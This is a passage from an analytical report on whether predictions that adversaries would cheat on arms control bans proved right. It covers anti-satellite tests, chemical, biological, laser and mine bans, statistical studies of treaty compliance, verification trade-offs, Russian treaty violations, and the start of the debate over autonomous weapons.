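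No country is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite in a test between November 2021 and the start of December 2026. A stronger forecast, that Russia and China would exploit American restraint by destroying more satellites, would therefore have been wrong so far. But the previous gaps between such tests, from 1985 to 2007 and from 2008 to 2019, were much longer than these five years, and no international pledge covered either of them.

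### Weapons that leave no debris

Neither the pledge nor the American test ban of the 1980s covered other kinds of testing, and all the major space powers have carried out such tests. In October 1997 the Pentagon aimed two ground-based lasers at an American satellite 420 kilometres up. The larger laser was damaged in the test, but the other, a 30-watt laser meant for aiming, dazzled or damaged the satellite's sensor.

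Before destroying Cosmos 1408 in 2021, Russia had flown the same type of missile for years, mostly without a target. Its satellites have also released objects at high speed, about 250 kilometres an hour in 2017 and 700 in July 2020. American officials called the 2020 release an anti-satellite test, while Russia describes the satellites as inspectors. China has launched missiles similar to its 2007 weapon without hitting anything in orbit. The Space Review's *Through a glass, darkly* examines one of these launches, in May 2013, which went unusually high and may have been an anti-satellite test.

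In late October 2026 a Chinese satellite named Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three unnamed people quoted in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed only that the department was aware of a test. *China Conducts Test Of Kinetic Space Weapon In Low-Earth Orbit*, a brief 2026 item by the Texas station News Radio 690 KTSM, says that the test left no debris.

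If the reports are right, China has tested the kind of weapon that its own draft treaty would ban. China broke no promise, because the draft never became a treaty and the weapon was not nuclear. The United States plans to put hundreds or thousands of interceptors into orbit under its Golden Dome missile-defence programme, with a first test in 2028. American officials worry that the Chinese interceptor could also attack satellites, but the American interceptors could do so too.

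In conflicts so far, countries have relied on methods that leave satellites intact. The Secure World Foundation finds that countries in current wars use only non-destructive methods, such as jamming.

### An alleged nuclear weapon

In February 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Officials linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia had launched two years earlier into an unusually high orbit with high radiation. They did not say that the satellite carried a warhead. Russia says the satellite tests equipment, and President Putin has said he opposes putting nuclear weapons in space.

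The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Russia has joined, forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the 1963 test ban forbids exploding them there. Neither treaty prohibits designing such a weapon on the ground. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The veto was not reassuring, but the public evidence does not establish a violation.

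### Why countries held back

The most common explanation for restraint is that debris threatens the tester's own satellites, and it accounts well for American behaviour since the 1990s. In 2001 the Air Force, which operated most military satellites, openly criticised an Army ASAT programme because its debris could hit friendly spacecraft. India chose a target in low orbit so that most of the debris would fall quickly. China, which has not destroyed a satellite since 2007, also has reason to avoid creating debris. A fragment of Cosmos 1408 passed within 15 metres of a Chinese research satellite in January 2022. Debris later damaged a window on a spacecraft used to carry crews to China's space station, and the government had to launch an uncrewed replacement, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026).

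Andropov probably adopted the Soviet moratorium to stop American weapons that he expected to be better than his own, rather than to limit debris. Soviet tests had created nearly 900 large fragments by 1982 without causing much visible concern in Moscow. The prospect of debris also did not deter China from testing in 2007 or Russia in 2021, when Russia put its own cosmonauts at risk.

The tests' low military value probably matters too. A government that has hit one satellite learns less from hitting a second, and it can practise on missiles that never reach orbit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, written after UN talks in July 2026, argues that debris-creating tests offer little to the countries that conduct them. Diplomats at those talks broadly agreed that debris was dangerous but disagreed about which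 weapons to limit and how to verify the limits.

Restraint in the 1980s was partly reciprocal, since Congress tied its ban to Soviet conduct and Andropov had tied his promise to what other countries did in space. Neither government needed inspectors to see whether the other had destroyed a satellite. This makes the administration's refusal to negotiate even a test ban harder to defend on grounds of verification, though it could still argue that such a ban would have preserved a Soviet lead.

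One of the agency's premises, that losing a few satellites could cripple American forces, is also less true than it was in 1984. It still holds where the military depends on a handful of satellites, as it does for missile warning. For communications, however, the military can now use networks of thousands of small satellites, such as SpaceX's Starlink. An enemy would have to shoot down a great many of them one by one, so a small secret stock of interceptors is less dangerous than it was.

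These networks may also make a nuclear weapon more attractive to Russia, which has far fewer satellites to lose than the United States. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes serious Russian thinking about making low orbit unusable for everyone in a nuclear conflict. Damage to its own satellites would not deter a government with that aim. But Russia would also destroy the satellites of China, its most important partner.

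## The predictions compared with the outcomes

Anti-satellite weapons are the last of the six episodes. The table gives short answers to the five test questions for each episode, and its last column gives a verdict on the non-compliance argument.

| Episode | Who predicted what | Did the suspected states join? | Did they break the rule? | Did a breach bring an advantage or end the ban? | Did the prediction prevent or weaken a ban? | Verdict |
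|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1925 | American officers and senators: any nation in danger will use it | The main European powers did; Japan not until 1970 | Hardly at all against one another; Italy and Iraq did against weaker parties | Italy and Iraq could have done the same without a ban; the ban survived | It helped keep the United States out until 1975 | Mostly wrong about who |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Almost nobody publicly predicted Soviet cheating | Yes | Yes, on an enormous scale | No advantage shown; the ban survived | No | Would have been right about who, probably wrong that the ban would fail |
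| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Senators: several named states will stay out, and Russia and Iran will cheat | Most did, some much later; North Korea and Egypt did not | Russia and Syria did; unproven for Iran | None they would have lacked without a ban; the ban survived | It delayed American approval and added conditions | Right about some, wrong that the ban would fail |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Officials: the weapon will spread | China and Russia did; North Korea did not | No established breach | None known | Hardly | No forecast of cheating to score |
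| Mines, 1997 | Critics: Russia, China and others will stay out, so the treaty will miss the problem | No | Not bound; Ukraine, a party, broke the treaty under attack | Russia would have had its mines anyway; five members left | Only slightly, since the American refusal was mainly about military value | Right about who, wrong so far that the ban would fail |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1984 and 2022 | Reagan administration: Moscow could hide interceptors. Later sceptics: Russia and China will not copy the American pledge | No treaty to join; neither made the pledge | Moscow kept its own moratorium | Does not apply | Yes, in 1984 | Untestable for 1984; right in 2022 about who would not join |

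### Four kinds of result

A forecast of cheating can be wrong about who will cheat, right about who will cheat but wrong that the ban will fail, or right about both. If the forecast helps prevent an agreement, nobody can test it.

The American forecasts about gas were mostly wrong about who would break the ban. Ruggles and Wadsworth were advising a country with a huge chemical industry about enemies of similar size, and countries like that fought one another for nearly six years with hardly any gas on the battlefield. Their forecasts covered any nation in danger, however, so a defender could cite Italy and Iraq, which used gas against Ethiopia and Iran. In those two cases, the forecast was right about both the cheating and the failure of the ban. The argument also helped keep the United States out of the ban, but the forecast could still be tested because the European powers joined anyway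 and then went to war.

For the laser ban, there is no prediction of cheating to compare with the outcome. The evidence known so far would count against such a prediction, though outsiders can rarely tell what kind of laser a ship has used.

Biological weapons are the hardest case to classify. Anyone who had predicted that the Soviet Union would cheat would have been right, but whether the ban failed is open to dispute. Its purpose was to end germ weapons programmes, and the largest in the world grew for well over a decade while it was in force. A reader could reasonably conclude that the ban failed, and that a forecast of both Soviet cheating and failure would have been right.

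The case for a milder verdict is that the non-compliance argument holds only if the honest side loses something through the treaty. The United States had already given up its germ weapons, the Soviet programme was older than the treaty, and nobody has shown that the programme gave Moscow a usable advantage. So the forecast that the ban was not worth having would probably have been wrong. New Soviet documents could overturn this conclusion, for example by showing that Soviet leaders expanded the programme because they expected the treaty to give them a monopoly.

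The senators of 1997 were right about Russia's secret chemical agents and wrong about most of the countries they expected to stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Do Weapons Prohibitions Work?*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that bans which include countries owning the weapon have led those countries to destroy their arsenals. The convention led to such destruction on a very large scale, so this report does not count it as a failure. Syria is the obvious objection, and the ban completely failed the people of Khan Shaykhun. But without the convention, Assad would probably have kept the chemicals he gave up as well as the stocks he hid.

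How accurate the predictions about the mine ban look depends on when they are judged. Critics in 1997 correctly named the big countries that would stay out, and they thought a treaty without those countries would matter little. In 2021, when almost every member was keeping its promise, they looked plainly wrong about the second point. Since then Ukraine has broken the treaty and five members have left, the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The ban as a whole has not failed, since 162 parties remain, but it has failed close to Russia, where all the losses are. Somebody who said in 1997 that members would drop the ban if Russia attacked one of them would have been right about both Ukraine and the countries that left, but the American critics of the time were mostly worried about Korea.

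The 1984 argument against limits on anti-satellite weapons cannot be tested, because the administration used it to justify not negotiating. The Soviet moratorium suggests only that a ban on destructive tests might have held. Untestable cases can also make the sceptics look less accurate than they were, because governments may drop the bans where warnings of cheating are most convincing.

### Why the six cases give no success rate

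In none of the six episodes, taken as a whole, were the predictions right about both. This doesn't show that the non-compliance argument is nearly always wrong, because the episodes were chosen for being famous and a different choice would change the result. Scharre and Lamberth's list of historical attempts at arms control includes several failures that are not among the six, such as the popes' ban on the crossbow, the rules for submarine warfare and the ban on bombing undefended cities. German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty would be another. Their list also includes successes that few people remember, such as the ban on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays.

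Leaving out anti-satellite weapons, there are five episodes, and the sceptics were not right about both predictions in any of them. Five cases would be too few to support a firm conclusion even if they had been chosen at random. If the sceptics were right about both in 45 per cent of all bans, five random draws would still miss every such case about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Counting biological weapons as such a case would raise the observed rate from zero to one in five. The cases are also not independent, because Moscow is a main suspect in most of them and gas appears twice. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of 128 agreements, which suggests that the six episodes here cover little of the field.

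### What might explain the differences

The usual explanation is the weapon's military value. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the legal scholar Crootof compared past bans and found that most failed bans covered weapons that were both extremely effective and hard to replace. She quotes a writer of 1928 who thought that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". In an article for Lawfare, she listed ineffectiveness and the existence of substitutes first among the traits that help a ban succeed. Blinding lasers had a substitute, because armies could still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates gas and germ weapons as unreliable, hard to control and replaceable by conventional weapons for most purposes.

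Biological weapons fit this explanation worst. American planners saw little use for them, yet by far the largest secret violation of the six involved them. A weapon's value evidently depends on who is judging it, and Soviet biologists who wanted money for genetics had their own reasons to rate these weapons highly. The explanation also risks being circular, because people tend to call a weapon useless after armies have given it up. Crootof herself treats gas as an exception, since it has proved useful in many situations and is still under one of the more effective bans. Scharre and Lamberth note that gas has some military value even if it kills nobody, because soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot less well.

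If each side can see what the other is doing, neither has much reason to cheat, because the other would notice and stop complying too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets out this argument, drawing on Coe and Vaynman's work. The argument fits anti-satellite tests, which nobody can hide, and Soviet germ factories, which outsiders could not see into. It fits gas worst, because Iraq kept using it for years after UN specialists had confirmed the attacks.

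Dodge gives the older example of the German cruiser Admiral Hipper, which was officially 10,000 tons but displaced 14,475, even though warships are hard to hide. When questions arose about the Bismarck, a senior British naval planner said that the main safeguard against such a breach was "the good faith of the signatories". Philip Noel-Baker, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament, agreed with the sceptics about Germany. He thought inspection there could have worked, but that after 1925 other governments had no general will to enforce it. Being able to see violations seems to help only when somebody intends to respond to them.

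The ability to retaliate explains the use of gas better than any other factor, since the governments that used gas attacked opponents who had little or none. It is worst at explaining the use of mines. Ukraine's ability to lay mines did not deter Russia, because a minefield mainly protects the side that lays it, so each army wants its own whatever the other does.

Retaliation can also destroy restraint. In the summer of 1940 Germany and Britain were still trying to limit their bombing to military targets, although British bombers were so inaccurate that they hit cities anyway. On 24 August several German bombers got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. According to Scharre and Lamberth, each government thought it was only answering the other when Britain bombed Berlin and Hitler then turned to bombing British cities.

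The hedges a complying state keeps against cheating explain how much cheating hurts better than they explain whether it happens. American nuclear weapons and vaccines limited what Moscow could gain from germ weapons, but Moscow built germ weapons anyway, so biological weapons are again the worst fit. Mines fit better, because Finland and Poland had destroyed their stockpiles and left the treaty when they began to think they might need mines. A hedge can also look like cheating, which was the problem with the secret American biodefence projects.

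States have sometimes persisted with weapons that endanger their own people, even though such weapons ought to be easier to give up. Gas can blow back, mines can maim a country's own farmers, and debris from a satellite test can hit the tester's own spacecraft. The case that fits this expectation worst is Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test, which destroyed a satellite while two Russian cosmonauts were in orbit. The Soviet germ programme also continued after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Leaders may accept such harm more readily when it falls on other people.

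Four of these five factors should have kept Moscow away from germ weapons, and only secrecy favoured cheating. This case is a reason to take secrecy seriously, but it is only one case. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and six episodes cover at most six of them, so a determined writer could rank almost any factor first. Crootof concedes that it is tempting, and "not inaccurate", to treat every ban as unique.

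### What counts as success

If a ban succeeds only when nobody cheats, the laser ban is the only one that has succeeded, as far as is known. The countries that promised not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests have also kept their word, but the countries under most suspicion are not among them. By this standard the sceptics were right about nearly all the bans, but critics of almost any law would be right too, because almost every law is sometimes broken.

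Scharre and Lamberth use a looser standard of success. They ask whether an agreement restrained what states did, and they accept that success is often partial. They describe the Biological Weapons Convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions", while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says it "has been notoriously violated". Both descriptions are fair, since most members have apparently complied and the Soviet Union did not.

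A stricter test is whether the weapon was used less than it would have been without the ban. Crootof comes close to this when she counts a ban as successful if states enact it and it limits the weapon's use. The stricter test is probably the most sensible standard and certainly the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe the world without the ban. CSIS acknowledges that it is hard to prove a ban strengthened the norm against using a weapon.

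The evidence is best for mines, since production, trade and the number of governments laying them all fell after the treaty. Crootof writes that it would be difficult to call a ban successful if the countries that make or use the weapon stayed out, yet she describes the mine ban as "relatively effective". The two statements are compatible partly because 36 former producers joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention probably passes too, because no army can use gas that its members have destroyed. The Geneva Protocol is less certain, since the United States and Japan did not use gas against each other even though neither was bound by it. Countries so rarely used lasers or germ weapons, or ran destructive anti-satellite tests, in the years before each promise that their later restraint proves little.

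The third standard is that countries which comply should end up no worse off than they would have been without a ban. The non-compliance argument is mainly about this standard. Keith Payne, who wrote the foreword to Dodge's study, judges American arms control largely by whether it weakened the United States, and sees a "near consistent record of failure". But much of the study is about naval and nuclear treaties, and the compliers did much better in the six episodes here. Soviet germ weapons and Russian nerve agents did not leave the United States worse off than it would have been with no treaty, and Ethiopia had no gas to give up. Ukraine is the doubtful case, because it destroyed many mines before a war in which it wanted them.

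But the countries that complied did well largely because they had accepted bans under which cheating could not hurt them much. In two of the episodes, over anti-satellite weapons in 1984 and mines in Korea, American officials argued that giving up the weapon could do serious harm, and both times the United States refused to accept a ban. Ukraine joined the mine treaty and broke it once it was fighting for survival. None of the six episodes tests a ban on a weapon that could decide a war if one side secretly kept it.

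## What studies of many treaties find

Political scientists have also studied much larger samples than these six episodes, including treaties on nuclear weapons. Their work gives a better idea of how often states keep their promises, but states choose which promises to make, which is a problem for these studies as well as for the single cases.

### A century of wars

The widest count of behaviour in war comes from Morrow (2009), *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a book manuscript that followed his 2007 article. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow judged how each state treated each enemy it fought in nine areas, such as prisoners of war, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. Working mainly from later histories, his team scored how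 serious and frequent the violations were and sorted the cases into four levels.

Of 947 cases, 41 per cent showed full compliance and another 32 per cent had only minor or infrequent violations. Frequent major violations occurred in 21 per cent, and in 6 per cent the state more or less ignored the rule. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier can't use gas unless his commanders issue it, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a prisoner. The enemy may take such a killing for official policy and retaliate, and both sides then behave worse.

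Part of the good record for gas comes from how Morrow counted. If the specialist histories did not mention a state using gas or germs, he recorded full compliance, even if the state had none, because he reasoned that it could have made some. For bombing, however, he left out countries that had no air force. The comparison therefore makes the gas ban look better than it should, though it is hard to say by how much. The data also cover only use during a war, so a secret programme such as Biopreparat does not count as a violation.

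Morrow found that enemies tend to behave alike. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the two sides' levels of compliance differed by no more than one. Ratification of the relevant treaty was by itself a weak predictor of a state's compliance, but when both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's violations.

Democracies behaved better when they had ratified, while for other governments ratification made little difference beyond this mutual deterrence. This supports Dodge's view that democracies take treaties more seriously. But democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, which complicates her view. Their bombing campaigns account for about a third of the gap.

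A government can also treat two enemies quite differently in the same war. The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's finished book, notes that the Allies were more willing to take prisoners in Europe than in the Pacific. Posner explains in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state may break a rule if it would gain from doing so even after the enemy stopped obeying too. To apply that test, a forecaster has to know how much the rule disadvantages each side, not just the adversary's general character.

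### Promises that cost little

Most states keep most treaties. *On Compliance* (1993), by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and then find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it every time. The paper argues that when a state falls short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that change takes, so the remedy is more often talks and technical help than punishment. This account fits America's missed deadline for destroying its chemical weapons very well, but it doesn't fit Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, at all.

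Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties and that this has needed little enforcement. But they argued that states comply because they mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs heavier penalties.

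A treaty can have a high compliance rate without changing what any state does. Suppose that 80 of 100 states would never build a certain weapon and 20 would. All 80 join a ban, along with 10 of the other 20. If the ban changes nobody's mind, 80 of its 90 parties still comply, or 89 per cent. If it persuades half of the 10 to give up the weapon, the rate rises only to 94 per cent.

The laser ban is open to this objection because armies gave up little. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much less open to it, because Russia destroyed a stockpile of 40,000 tonnes under inspection. We can learn little from either case about a ban on something states badly want.

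The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does concern such a weapon. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the other parties promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, more than 190 countries have signed since 1970, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections. But Iraq, Libya and North Korea secretly worked on one while they were parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

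This record doesn't prove that the treaty stopped anyone, because states with no interest in the bomb are the most likely to ratify. Sweden, for example, had studied building a bomb for years but had largely dropped the idea before it ratified in 1970. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study of many countries over several decades, and still found that parties to the treaty were less likely to pursue the bomb.

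Their correction can use only what researchers can observe, and no data set includes a leader's private wish for a bomb. They also collected 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, with differing results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect. This is hard partly because almost every country has joined, leaving very few outsiders for comparison. The treaty probably restrained some governments, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

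### Inspection and secrecy

Some deep agreements are never made because there is no acceptable way to check compliance. In the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

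In the opening section's example, inspectors who catch half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded (τ = 0.5) bring the total chance of exposure to 0.55. That is just enough to deter a cheater who would lose 10 if exposed and expects to gain 5.5 by arming. A deal is possible if the inspected state can safely allow monitoring up to τ = 0.7, but not if monitoring above 0.4 would show its enemy where to bomb.

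Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

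Between the wars, governments limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in a dock that spies could watch. Aircraft limits would have needed inspectors, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain did not want inspectors to see how weak its defences were, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Spies missed the Bismarck's extra tonnage, but they could hardly have missed a whole undeclared battleship.

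The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides agreed to more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, American monitors used a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones as they left, without revealing the permitted missiles' design.

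All three settings fit the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and officials who dislike inspections for other reasons may well cite secrecy. The model also assumes that, with perfect monitoring, the honest side would learn of the other's arming at once and respond as fast as it would have without a treaty, so the treaty could not leave it militarily worse off. Sceptics would reject that assumption. Dodge's main complaint is that democracies respond more slowly once they have a treaty to protect, and if she is right, good inspections alone won't be enough to make a treaty work.

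### Which weapons states have controlled

Scharre and Lamberth's review was broader and looser, covering attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They considered whether a limit is practical and how much states want it, which depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. States have banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful.

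Simple rules have usually lasted better than complicated ones. Complete bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers have mostly held. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime. The Soviet-American nuclear treaties were very complicated, but only two countries had to agree, and the limits applied in peacetime.

A limit's legal status seems to matter much less. The Australia Group's export controls are not legally binding, but governments follow them. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet without a treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with it.

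Two analysts made these judgements after they already knew how each case had turned out. They admit that views about which weapons are inhumane are not always logical, which makes it hard to apply their method to a new weapon in advance.

The Uppsala University review by Wan and colleagues sorts 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight each provides for, which ranges from independent inspection through self-reporting and consultation to none. Nearly 40 per cent provide for none. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The review, which came out of a two-day research event, does not measure whether states complied, and a treaty's oversight provisions alone don't show that. The laser ban has no inspectors, yet no breach has been established, while inspectors visited Libya for years without finding its hidden mustard agent.

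Wan and colleagues think verification needs mutual trust while both sides are highly vulnerable, and that this condition has disappeared. The sceptics also doubt that it can return while the present rivalries last.

### The case against arms control

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China do not want what Americans mean by stability. In his view, they want to displace the United States as the leading power, and their weapons serve that aim, so they will not accept limits that matter. He thinks American negotiators wrongly assume that the other side shares their goals. Dodge quotes a similar argument from the strategist Colin Gray, who considered arms control either impossible or unimportant. Gray reasoned that enemies who badly need a treaty are too hostile to agree on one, and that countries friendly enough to agree don't need it.

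Like Gray, Downs and his colleagues doubted that most treaties change much. But they disagreed with him about the remedy, because they thought stronger enforcement could support deeper agreements.

Trachtenberg relies on official statements and the two countries' military build-ups, not on a count of agreements kept and broken. His argument also predicts refusal to join more directly than it predicts cheating. It is too strong as a general rule, since Germany and Britain did not use gas on each other's armies even while each was trying to destroy the other. Coe and Vaynman give one reason such restraint is possible, which is that enemies with opposed aims can still both gain by avoiding the cost of an arms race.

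Dodge would reply that the Soviet Union used agreements to get ahead. It greatly increased its stock of warheads after the first nuclear limits of 1972, and she cites Henry Kissinger's later worry that the talks had made some in Congress unwilling to face the Soviet build-up. But the increase is better evidence of a badly chosen limit than of cheating. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile, so most of the Soviet increase was legal. The United States was adding warheads too.

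The sceptics have a stronger case with two actual violations. Christopher Ford, then a senior arms control official at the State Department, covered both in a review of American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020, published on New Paradigms Forum.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it was "a clear violation" of the treaty.

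The other was the 9M729, the Russian cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty. By 2004 Russia was openly saying that it wanted to change or end the treaty. It probably began developing the missile in secret around then and first flight-tested it in 2008, seven years after the treaty's inspections ended. Russia later deployed several battalions of the missile while denying American charges of a violation.

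Yet the same reports found Russia in compliance with the main treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, from START in the 1990s to New START, which took effect in 2011. For several years, then, Russia secretly violated one nuclear treaty with the United States while complying with another. New START had inspectors, which may explain the difference. Its limits may also have required little of Russia, as Downs and his colleagues might have guessed. A forecast based only on Russia's character would have been wrong about one of the two treaties until at least 2020.

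American suspicions could also be mistaken. In the 1980s the reports cast doubt on whether Soviet underground tests were staying within an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. According to Ford, joint experiments with Soviet scientists then showed that the Soviet Union had not cheated.

Ford's review lists the breaches that one government alleged, but doesn't show what share of all Moscow's obligations they represent. It also stops in 2020. Russia later violated New START openly, refusing inspections and suspending the treaty in February 2023. This fits Ford's finding that Moscow's compliance worsens when relations do. If he is right, limits are least reliable when countries most need them.

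### What to do after detection

Iklé's question of 1961, what a state does after it has caught a cheat, has a partial answer in four more recent cases.

| Breach | American charge | American response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | Declared a violation in 1985 | Refused to conclude new nuclear treaties until it was corrected | Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and was dismantling the radar by 1991 |
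| 9M729 missile (INF Treaty) | Public in 2014 | Years of complaints, then withdrawal in 2019 | Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended |
| Limits on observation flights (Open Skies Treaty) | First complaints in 2005 | Complaints, then withdrawal in 2020 | Russia resolved some complaints, then left too |
| Refusal of inspections (New START) | Public in January 2023 | Withheld its own data in return | Russia suspended the treaty, which expired in February 2026 with no successor |

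Ford and Dodge disagree about why the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Ford quotes the 1990 compliance report, which credited America's "uncompromising demand" for strict compliance. Dodge credits the change inside the Soviet government and says American pressure had little effect. Both probably mattered. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the next treaty, so threatening to withhold it could work, whereas an earlier Soviet leader might have let the talks die. In her later book, Vaynman also finds that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible.

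Washington had much less to withhold over the missile that violated the INF Treaty. When the United States left the treaty, Russia got what it had wanted since about 2004 and could blame the United States for the collapse. Iklé would have advised doing more than ending the treaty, such as deploying weapons that Russia would have made concessions to avoid.

Dodge's best example of a promised response that never came is New START. Before the Senate approved the treaty, the State Department said that Russia would be deterred from cheating because the United States could quickly load many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. When Russia stopped inspections, the United States did not load them. A senior official said there was no evidence that Russia had broken the treaty's limits. Dodge fairly replies that such evidence is hard to get without inspectors. Still, loading extra warheads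 in response to a breach of the inspection rules might have ended the limits, which were the part of the treaty that Washington most wanted to keep.

### Predicting cheating or preparing for it

None of these studies gives the odds that a particular state will break a new ban on a weapon it values. Morrow's figures describe conduct in wars, much of it towards prisoners and civilians. The NPT had a handful of secret violators among its many parties, most of which may never have wanted a bomb. But the evidence does give reason for more suspicion if the weapon is valuable and easy to hide, if relations are bad, and if the cheater can expect no serious response.

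A government needs much less certainty to justify preparing for cheating than to predict it. In the opening example, mutual restraint was worth 4 and being cheated meant a loss of 6. The hedge cut that loss to 1 but took away 0.5 whether or not the adversary cheated. Because it saves 5 each time the adversary cheats, the hedge is worth having if the chance of cheating is above 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the ban is worth 2 without the hedge and 2.5 with it. A government that thinks the adversary will probably comply should therefore both sign and prepare. The calculation changes if no hedge can make the loss bearable, as might be true for a country that had given up its nuclear arsenal and faced an adversary with a secret one.

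Several of the sceptics' own proposals are ways to prepare for cheating. Dodge wants a separate team to challenge the negotiators' assumptions. He also wants Congress to demand a list of likely violations and specific penalties before it approves a treaty. Ford listed Russian breaches to make the next agreement easier to verify and enforce, and he still wanted one that included China.

Dodge goes further, concluding that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties of the usual kind. That follows only if democracies cannot prepare properly once they have signed. The New START episode partly supports her, but the Krasnoyarsk case counts against her, because the Reagan administration publicly named the violation and attached a consequence to it while the treaty was still in force. She concedes that a list of penalties could not bind later presidents and Congresses,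 so even a well-prepared country would depend on whoever was in office when the cheating was discovered.

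## The argument in the talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The parties to the CCW, the convention under which governments banned blinding lasers, have discussed these weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules, but agreed only to work on an instrument that might not be binding. American opponents of a ban have long predicted that Russia and China would violate one, but governments in the talks rarely mention cheating in public.

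### Who has made the argument

Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, made an early case against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They doubted a ban would restrain the countries most likely to build the weapons, but much of their case did not depend on anybody cheating. They expected autonomy to arrive gradually, as engineers handed one task after another to machines, so negotiators would struggle to define where a ban should begin. They also thought a ban might lead to more civilian deaths if machines could aim more accurately than soldiers.

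The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, relied more directly on the prediction of cheating. In its 2021 final report, it opposed a global ban, partly because nobody could verify one, and said that commitments from states such as Russia or China would probably be "empty". This is close to a pure non-compliance argument, because it predicts that specific states would promise to comply and then cheat.

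Yet in the same report the commission urged the United States to seek Russian and Chinese commitments that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and called for research into ways of verifying future agreements on military AI. It evidently thought some Russian and Chinese promises were worth having. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though outsiders have no way to check compliance.

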